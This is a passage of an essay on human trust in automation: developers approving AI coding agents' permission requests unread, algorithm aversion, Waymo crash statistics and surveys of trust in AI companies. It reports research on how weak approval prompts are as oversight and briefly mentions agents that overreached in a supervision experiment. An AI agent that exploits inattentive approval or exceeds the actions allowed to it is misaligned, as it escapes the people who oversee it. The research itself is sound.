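The hardest objection to answer is that the testers may have been inattentive, or just tired of prompts, rather than too trusting. Anthropic's own data give this reading some support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since rejecting a plan often just means wanting something different, but people who overrule the agent that often do not regard it as infallible.

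The remedy should depend on why developers approve bad commands. If they overestimate the agent, better information about its failures might help. If they are worn out by prompts, they may already know that it fails, and showing them fewer prompts would probably help more.

Some developers also choose to turn permission checks off, which is different from gradually ceasing to read them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. This fits the finding that auto-approval rises with experience.

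The decision can be a good one. In the earlier example, finding the one bad request in 1,000 took more than four hours of checking. For a developer working in a disposable copy of a project, that is a waste of time, and the developer could catch almost no bad requests while having a perfectly accurate view of the agent's reliability. On a system that holds customers' records, four hours of checking may be worthwhile. A low detection rate is thus strong evidence that approval prompts are a weak safeguard, but it is evidence of overtrust only where people rely on those prompts to protect something that matters.

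### How developers decide what to approve

A survey from autumn 2026 helps to explain why developers approve so many permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

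Some answers closely match Bainbridge's argument. In the survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times. But interviewees also mentioned deadlines and the large number of requests, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

The respondents also claimed to be selective. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If people really behaved this way, skipping routine requests would be an efficient use of attention. But Anthropic's testers mostly did not stop at a clearly dangerous command, as a selective reader should have. The two groups are different, but people may well overestimate how closely they read.

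Salerno and colleagues also describe a similar finding from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. Yet they explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services, so developers were somewhat more careful where a mistake could expose secrets.

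Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. It is therefore hard to attribute the lack of checking to a high opinion of the agent, because these developers evidently don't trust its code enough to leave it unread.

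Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by using any safeguard more, such as restricting what the agent could access. The researchers compared the autonomy developers granted in 11 kinds of work with how those developers handled seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

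Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It probably arose because developers who are more deeply involved with agents both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, not because hearing about problems made them careless. The adjustment probably did not capture all of that involvement.

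All of this is self-reported. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and some developers may also rely on other checks, since 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But if developers skipped reviews mainly when little was at stake, those working on safety-critical systems should have skipped fewer. Yet the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. This is probably the survey's best evidence of overtrust, although it covers few people and does not show whether the actions they approved were dangerous.

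Developers who inspected diffs, which show line-by-line changes to code, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission request is harder to assess because the developer has to predict what a command will do, often while doing other work.

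Bainbridge's concern about operators who cannot judge the system's decisions also applies to the developers in the survey. Half of them agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not understand. Parasuraman and colleagues also found complacency in the flight simulator when participants had other tasks to do. Those participants could at least recognise a malfunction when they looked for one, whereas a developer who does not understand the code may look at a mistake and still approve it.

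## The view that trust lags behind reliability

The third view is that machines improve faster than people's willingness to rely on them. Anthropic's "deployment overhang" is one version of this view. Most of the evidence, though, comes from forecasting experiments and driverless taxis, where researchers have measured how much better the machine is. If a machine makes fewer errors than a person, leaving tasks to the person leads to more errors.

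Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people insist on machines that never fail but accept deaths caused by human drivers as part of getting around. In Slotkin's view, this double standard leads to more deaths because it slows the adoption of safer cars.

The first view also allows for a lag, but a short one. In Gao and Lee's model, the gap between trust and performance halves in each period, as long as the operator can see how well the machine performs. The third view holds that the gap can last for years, because most people never use the machine or because they judge its errors more harshly than a person's.

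### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence for a double standard comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. They define algorithm aversion as choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better, and they ran five studies of when it happens. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. It had two stages:

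1. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students, along with the students' true results. Another made its own forecasts and saw the results. Another did both, and a control group skipped this stage.
2. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

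A later study asked 1,036 people online to forecast how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* rework the original data and give the numbers who chose the model in each study:

| What people had seen | Chose the model (business students) | Chose the model (air passengers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
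| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

The model was the better choice in every group, but people who had seen its forecasts were much less likely to choose it. Seeing their own forecasts miss did not make people less likely to bet on themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

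The drop was smaller in the task about air passengers, where the participants' error was about twice the model's. In the task about business students, their error was only 15% to 21% larger than the model's. People may therefore respond to the size of a machine's advantage, although the two studies also had different participants and payment rules.

Participants started with high expectations of the model. In the air-passenger study, the control group expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. People who had watched the model came closer, expecting about 15. But estimates of the model's average error became less accurate. The model was off by about 4.4 places, while the control group guessed 5.1 and people who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 6.5.

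Even so, they did not conclude that they were better forecasters than the model. Those who had seen both thought, on average, that they would be off by 8.3 places, yet 58% bet on themselves. The effect also appeared among participants who individually thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right. Of these, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. People did underestimate the model's accuracy, at least on average error, but that only partly explains why they relied on it too little, since many bet against a model they rated above themselves.

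Participants who chose the human over the model may have been gambling. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World* describes later research by Dietvorst and Bharti, which suggests that people will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one, and that human forecasts vary enough to offer that chance. This explanation doesn't fit the 2015 results well, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction.

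A follow-up gives another reason to doubt that the problem is simply a low opinion of the algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) told all participants that a model for predicting students' test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

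### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, questioned whether people distrust algorithms in general. They gave everyone identical advice and varied only whether they attributed it to an algorithm or to other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and then guessed again. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

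weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and changed their answer to 153 would score 50%. On average, people moved 45% of the way to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. They also preferred algorithmic advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and on average the researchers predicted that people would prefer human advice.

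Logg and colleagues also reran part of the air-passenger study without showing participants how the model had performed. They found that 88% chose the model over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Most participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups also chose the model, and none of the participants in Logg and colleagues' studies saw the algorithm make a mistake. Part of what looks like distrust of algorithms is people's confidence in their own judgment, as Gao and Lee's formula would predict. Self-confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect in a study where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

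Even people who prefer algorithms may rely on them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, and told others that their advice came from one person. To be as accurate as possible, the first group should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. The second group should have moved halfway towards the person's estimate, but they moved 24% of the way.

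Experts were more resistant to advice than the public. When 70 US national security professionals made forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source, and they were less accurate than members of the public who received the same algorithmic advice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), summarizing earlier research, also reports that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in a field. If so, the people with the most say over adopting a system may also be the slowest to trust it.

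The laboratory evidence supports a narrower claim than Slotkin's. People often abandon a superior algorithm after watching it make a mistake, but they don't generally start out distrusting it. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. When they learned something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others did not.

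### The safety record of robotaxis

The best real-world evidence for the lag view comes from robotaxis, because researchers can compare them with human drivers on the same measure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made this comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They studied Waymo's cars, and Waymo was the only company in their data that published its driverless mileage.

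Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars travelled about 50 million miles with no human driver. They had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, 68% fewer than the roughly 203 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Companies had to report minor scrapes that drivers would never mention to the police. To make the comparison fair, Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. This involved judgment, but the method may well favor human drivers, because the human figure covers only crashes in police records. About half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

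Sixty-four crashes is a fairly small number, so the measured rate could be off by chance. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, which is still far below the human rate.

The results varied by city:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
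| Austin | 4% higher |

Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, so the sample from there is too small to show whether its cars drove better or worse than people. But the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco suggests that residents' trust should depend partly on where they live.

Waymo's cars had a larger advantage in injury crashes, with 81% fewer per mile than human drivers. They also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. If these rates held, there would be nearly three more police-reportable crashes for every million miles that people drove themselves instead of riding with Waymo.

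### How comfortable people are with robotaxis

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

Better understanding does not seem to have brought more confidence. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of US vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). JD Power's index of comfort and interest in buying stayed at 39 out of 100.

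People who have ridden in self-driving cars are far more positive about them than people who have not. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 US adults by Arizona State University researchers in February and March 2026. In that survey, 72% of past riders said they would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21% of other respondents. Pew found a similar gap when it counted only people who would be extremely or very comfortable, who made up 40% of past riders and 5% of everyone else.

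People who already felt comfortable with robotaxis were more likely to take a ride in the first place, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that people underestimate robotaxis until they try one. In the Arizona State survey, about 7% of adults had ridden in one and about 25% were comfortable riding alone. Even if riding changed nobody's mind, the survey would produce these figures if 20% of comfortable people and fewer than 3% of everyone else had taken a ride.

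That is plausible, because riders were unusual in other ways. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were about six times as likely as those with some college education. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable in general. Some of the gap probably comes from experience, since Batur and Pendyala found that having ridden predicted comfort better than anything else did. Researchers could measure how much by offering free rides to a random selection of people and surveying everyone before and after.

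Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments became less willing to use a forecasting model after watching it work, but people who have ridden in robotaxis are more willing to use them than people who have not. One difference is that the model erred visibly on nearly every attempt, while a robotaxi passenger will probably never experience a crash. Non-riders, who are less comfortable with robotaxis, may know them mainly through news of their failures.

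### Trust in partial driving automation

The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers came to trust partial driving automation more over those years and to think it safer. In partial automation, or Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Drivers' comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined over the same period. The report drew on annual surveys of licensed American drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation.

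The evidence that Level 2 (partial) automation prevents crashes is much weaker than the evidence for Waymo. IIHS (2024) found little sign of such an effect in crash records and insurance data. Its president said the technology was a convenience like power windows or heated seats rather than a safety feature.

The effect of partial automation is difficult to separate from that of the simpler safety systems that come with it. A bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, concluded from early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. Automotive Fleet reports that in later figures, Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but that HLDI found no further benefit from ProPILOT Assist.

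Those insurance data covered every kind of road, including residential streets where drivers would probably have switched the system off, according to Automotive Dive. IIHS therefore added police crash records to look separately at the highways where people are meant to use partial automation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on highways, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have had it on, so something else may explain the difference. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer crashes than those with lane departure prevention alone.

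*Convenience or safety system* (2024), the study behind these results, covered BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 and Rogues from 2017 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. Even so, people's trust shifted towards the technology with the weaker safety record, and they became less comfortable with the one that had the stronger record. IIHS warned in 2026 that many drivers put too much trust in Level 2, and that the monotony of supervising it can weaken their attention. Parasuraman and colleagues found much the same problem in a flight simulator.

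The trend has more charitable explanations. Level 2 leaves the driver in charge, so a driver can reasonably feel safe with it without believing that it prevents crashes. Many drivers have also used Level 2, whereas few have ridden in a robotaxi. Finally, the AAA Foundation asked about "Level 5" robotaxis, which could drive anywhere in any conditions but do not exist. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning they drive themselves only under certain conditions, so respondents may not have been thinking of the cars in the IIHS study.

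The AAA Foundation found, however, that comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over the same period, so drivers did not turn against full automation in general.

### The driver who is better than average

One explanation for the resistance is that people compare driverless cars with their own driving, which they overestimate. In Inverse's *Who's afraid of driverless cars*, psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon reasons that a car slightly safer than the average driver is a good choice for average and below-average drivers but not for excellent ones. If only 2% of drivers think they are below average, only that 2% will want the car.

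Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, found that people overestimate how safely they drive, and that the safer they think they are, the more safety they demand from a self-driving car. These attitudes were hard to change in three studies with 4,566 participants. The researchers suggest that people may hold out for a standard too high for the cars to meet.

A sober, alert driver can reasonably expect a robotaxi to be safer than the average human driver. A few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most people really are safer than average. If nine drivers out of ten have 3 crashes per million miles and the tenth has 13.6, the average is 4.06, which is the human rate in the IIHS study, and 90% of drivers do better than that.

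But Waymo's rate of 1.28 is less than half of even the safer group's 3. Drivers would have to believe that they crash less than a third as often as average to conclude that they would be safer driving themselves. Overconfidence can easily explain why people reject a car that is 10% safer than average, but it less convincingly explains why they reject one that is 68% safer, unless they don't know how safe it is or don't believe the figures.

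Shariff and colleagues also found that participants demanded more safety when an automated car was driving them than when another person was. They would have been passengers in both cases, so pride in their own driving can't explain this difference, which is closer to algorithm aversion.

### Whether discomfort amounts to undertrust

Showing that people undertrust robotaxis requires knowing how often they think robotaxis crash. Surveys of comfort don't measure this. In the Arizona State survey, 25% of people said they would be comfortable riding alone, but only 16% would be comfortable sharing the ride with strangers. The car and its crash rate are the same either way, so some of the discomfort must be about the strangers. JD Power found that 54% had high trust in self-driving vehicles to pick up food, compared with 31% to transport children. Even someone with an accurate idea of the crash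 rate could reasonably answer those two questions differently, because much more is at stake with children.

Other survey answers are better evidence of undertrust than discomfort is, because they are closer to beliefs about reliability. About one in five people in the Arizona State survey trusted that AI-powered transportation was more reliable. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo's crash rate was 71% below the human rate, only 9% of residents thought driverless cars were safe from crashes. However, someone could deny that a car is "safe from crashes" and still think it safer than a human driver.

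The surveys also ask about driverless cars in general, while the crash rates apply only to Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, partly because federal rules don't require it, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS cautions that its findings may not apply to other companies or new places. Someone in a city without Waymo can therefore be wary of driverless cars in general without ignoring good evidence about the ones they might eventually encounter.

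The crash data are also too limited to show much about deaths, which may be what people fear most. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so only about half a death would be expected with human drivers over the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, and even a perfect record would prove little. Slotkin cites newer figures from Waymo, covering more than 220 million miles, in which its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. These are the company's own figures, but they make it harder to argue that the advantage is confined to minor collisions. Deaths alone would still be too rare to compare with confidence, since only two or three would be expected with human drivers over that distance.

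"Lag" may not be the right word either. If trust lagged behind reliability, it should rise slowly as the cars improve or the evidence builds up. JD Power's index has barely moved since 2023, and the AAA Foundation found that comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025. The IIHS figures combine four years of driving, so they don't show whether Waymo's cars became safer, but they do show that the cars were already much safer than human drivers while comfort was declining. Slowness to learn could explain flat trust, but a decline needs some other cause, such as publicity about particular crashes or objections that have little to do with crash rates.

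## The view that public distrust is about control, not error rates

Some objections to AI would remain even if everyone knew its failure rates. A resident might accept that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers and still resent a company for running them on local streets without asking the people who live there. On the fourth view, much of the public's distrust is of this kind, because people are judging what AI companies want, who answers for any harm and who gets to decide. Low trust then doesn't necessarily mean that people have misjudged the technology's reliability.

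### Shared values and past performance

Lee and See's framework can accommodate this view, since purpose is one of their three bases of trust. Michael Siegrist and Timothy Earle, psychologists who study how the public judges risk, go further and treat two of the bases as separate attitudes. They define confidence as an expectation, based on past performance, that things will go as they have before. They define trust as a willingness to rely on someone whose values seem similar to one's own. This is narrower than the general sense of trust, so "value-based trust" is a clearer name. A good safety record can raise confidence in a company's cars, but it is a poor reason for value-based trust in a company whose goals differ from yours.

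Siegrist and Earle also argue that people interpret performance through their values. A company's critics may see a crash as proof of recklessness, while its admirers see it as bad luck.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that more trust is a poor goal in itself, and that people should trust those who are trustworthy and not those who aren't. In her account, trustworthiness requires honesty as well as competence and reliability. By that standard, someone who thinks an AI company is dishonest has a reason for distrust that even a low crash rate would not remove. They could still be wrong, because people can misjudge a company's honesty as badly as they misjudge a car's crash rate.

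### Trust in AI and in the companies that make it

If the fourth view is right, people should think better of AI's performance than of its purpose. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and asked how far they agreed with statements about generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. The rest of each row neither agreed nor disagreed:

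| Generative AI systems... | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| are capable of producing reliable content | 48.8% | 26.0% |
| are designed to operate with the public's best interest | 28.9% | 41.6% |
| can distinguish what is true and false | 25.6% | 48.4% |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3% | 52.8% |

The first two rows fit the view well, but the third does not, because people who doubt that a system can tell true from false doubt its competence. "Capable of producing reliable content" is also a weak standard, which a system that is right half the time would meet. So Americans do seem to suspect AI's purpose, but they are not satisfied with its performance either.

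Reasons for avoiding chatbots are similarly mixed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the February survey that also covered driverless cars, asked 2,502 people who did not use chatbots why they didn't. Concern about their personal information was a major reason for 54%, and distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for 45%. With minor reasons included, the figures are 78% and 75%, so accuracy put off nearly as many people as privacy did.

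Pew Research Center asked 5,119 respondents how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59% answered "not too much" or "none".

Young adults also distrust the leaders of AI companies. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, reports a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent figures in the industry to act responsibly. Majorities distrusted all nine, from Microsoft's Satya Nadella (65%) to Palantir's Alex Karp (81%). TechSpot reports that the respondents were aged 18 to 34. Adults under 30 are unusually wary of AI, so the figures may overstate distrust among adults in general.

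The wording of a question can also exaggerate distrust. Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 US adults in May 2026 for *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), and 36% said they did not trust AI at all. When shown a list of positive statements about US AI companies, only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy". Counting everyone else as distrustful would be a mistake, because only 28% agreed with a statement on the negative list that the companies are run by people who are not trustworthy, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement. YouGov's November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), avoids this problem by asking for a rating, but "in general" leaves respondents to decide whether they are rating honesty, competence or motives.

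People who want more control over AI companies may not trust anyone, including the government, to exercise it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in spring 2025. In that survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country, compared with an average of 54%. In Morning Consult's survey, people who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 percentage points. For the federal government, the margin was 28 points.

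### How Democrats and Republicans swapped places

A recent reversal between the US parties is perhaps the best evidence that people are judging more than performance. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026 and an earlier one from late 2024. Between the two surveys, the share of Democrats confident in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall share stayed at about 46%.

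Both parties' supporters can use the same chatbots, so a change in their reliability is very unlikely to have moved the two groups in opposite directions. Over the same period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Siegrist and Earle's theory would predict this pattern if people associate AI with whoever is in power.

The Rutgers researchers used a nonrandom online sample, but a similar shift appears in Pew's nationally representative panel of US adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Both surveys asked about responsibility or the public interest, so they don't show whether either party changed its mind about how often AI makes mistakes.

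Trust in ChatGPT also varies between countries far more than the product does. In Morning Consult's tracking, its net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) was 72.5 points in India, 18 in the US and 3 in Canada. Any differences in how well ChatGPT works across languages would hardly explain India's lead of about 70 points over Canada. Some of the gap may exist because people in some countries give positive survey answers more readily.

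### What robotaxi riders still want

The Arizona State survey allows a more direct test. If distrust came from misjudging reliability, experience should reduce it. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were much more comfortable with the idea of riding alone, and Batur and Pendyala report that these riders were also about three times as likely to trust that AI-powered transportation is more reliable.

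Riders, however, were just as likely as people who had never ridden to want two kinds of control. Three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and the same share wanted to be able to take manual control of the car if something went wrong.

Self-selection is less of a problem here than it was for comfort. Riders thought the technology was much more reliable than other people did, but wanted just as much oversight. Even if riding changed nobody's mind, the wish for oversight doesn't seem to depend much on how reliable people think the technology is.

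The question about whether communities should have a say is better evidence for the fourth view than the question about a manual override. Someone who wants an override "if something goes wrong" is thinking about failures, so that answer is partly about reliability. (An override might not help, since a passenger who has been reading would be badly placed to take over in an emergency, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.) Still, respondents give up nothing by agreeing that communities should have a say, and riders might be less keen on it than other people if it meant losing the service.

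A survey on AI more broadly shows a similar pattern. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results for 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, including 253 who had not used AI in the past month and 483 who had used it many times or almost every day:

| | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be positive | 9% | 29% |
| Expect a positive impact on education | 14% | 44% |
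| Expect a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% |

Heavy users were about three times as likely as non-users to expect good things from AI, yet they were just as worried about privacy. They were eight points less likely to want more regulation, but with groups this small that difference could be chance.

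Opposition to data centers can also change while people's general view of AI stays the same. It rose from 49% to 61% between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country did not change significantly (42% to 39%). People may object to a data center because of its noise or electricity use, but probably not because chatbots make mistakes.

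Heavy users of AI do differ from other people on who should oversee it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that 34% of Americans would trust their member of Congress over an AI company's chief executive on regulating AI, while 26% chose the executive. Among daily users, the executive led by 44% to 34%. Just Capital (2026), which surveyed 1,000 adults in August, found that 29% of daily users wanted an industry coalition to monitor AI safety, compared with 18% of all adults. So heavy users seem to want about as much oversight as everyone else but are more willing to let the industry provide it. This counts against the strongest form of the fourth view, which holds that experience has no bearing on value-based trust. However, the people who became daily users may have already liked the companies.

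### The cost of well-founded distrust

Distrust can do harm even when people have good reasons for it. If the IIHS crash rates held, a city that kept Waymo out because residents resented the company would have more crashes. Residents might decide that a say over their own streets is worth the extra crashes, but they can only weigh the two if they know roughly how many crashes to expect. Some of the people hurt would also have been happy to ride in a Waymo.

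Distrust of a company's motives can also lead people to misjudge its record, as Siegrist and Earle's theory implies. Someone might start by objecting to how Waymo operates and end up believing that its cars crash more often than they do. That person's distrust would be about control but would also be undertrust, so the third and fourth views can both be true of the same person.

It is sometimes reasonable to consider a company's motives when reading its figures. A person who doubts Waymo's honesty should give less weight to the company's own crash figures than to the IIHS study, though even that study relied on mileage that Waymo had published. Companies therefore have a practical reason to let outsiders check their data, because people who distrust a company can then accept evidence about its cars without taking its word.

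### Distrusting AI companies and using their products

Many Americans use AI while distrusting the companies that make it. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, but the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years. One might conclude that the distrust isn't serious.

These totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because if 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% lack confidence in the companies, as few as 8% of adults could be in both groups. Users' own answers are better evidence. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults.

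O'Neill noticed a similar gap in 2002. People told pollsters that they distrusted professionals and public institutions but kept relying on them, which she took as a reason to doubt that there was a real crisis of trust. For AI, the gap shows that disliking a company seldom stops people from using a product they find useful, but it doesn't show that they secretly trust the company. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe while believing that its maker will misuse their data, because a bad recipe does little harm and they are free to ignore it. Others have less choice, since 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI.

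Widespread use of AI also doesn't mean that people would accept it making decisions about them. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% did not want AI involved at all. A prisoner cannot reject a parole decision the way a chatbot user can reject an answer.

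This fits the fourth view, but it also fits a simple concern about errors. Even someone who cared only about error rates would want more checking of parole decisions than of recipes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the error rate the same and change only who has control. Dietvorst and colleagues came close. They found that people who knew a forecasting model's average error were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. But they tested people's control over their own forecasts, not a community's control over a company. A survey could test community control by giving everyone the same crash rate for a robotaxi service and telling only half of them that their city could suspend it.

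## How a single failure changes trust

People learn more about a system's reliability from a failure than from most successes, and the views differ on how well people use that evidence. If experience brings trust into line with reliability, a failure should lower trust roughly in proportion to what it reveals about the system's reliability. If operators come to trust automation too much, failures must lower trust too little, or their effect must fade too soon. If trust lags behind reliability, people may be overreacting to failures, as they seemed to when Dietvorst and colleagues showed them a forecasting model's mistakes. The fourth view is mainly about control, so it makes no clear prediction.

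### Trust after each success and failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked trust in an automated aid from one moment to the next. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to say which one of each pair they had seen before. For each pair, they:

1. chose a picture from memory
2. saw which picture the aid recommended
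3. made a final choice and learned whether it was correct
4. rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it erred. On average, their trust changed as follows (two other combinations were too rare to analyse):

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Change in trust |
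|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of a failure by comparing cases that differed only in whether the aid was right. When participants were right both times, bad advice lowered trust in the aid by 3.7 points and good advice raised it by 1.2. When they were wrong both times, the figures were 4.2 and 1.6. A failure therefore changed trust roughly three times as much as a success.

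Trust also depended on outcomes, not just on the aid's accuracy. When participants' first choice was correct, bad advice lowered their trust by 5.0 points if their final choice was wrong and by 3.7 points if it was right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how things turned out. This is worrying because people can learn as much about a system from a near miss as from an accident.

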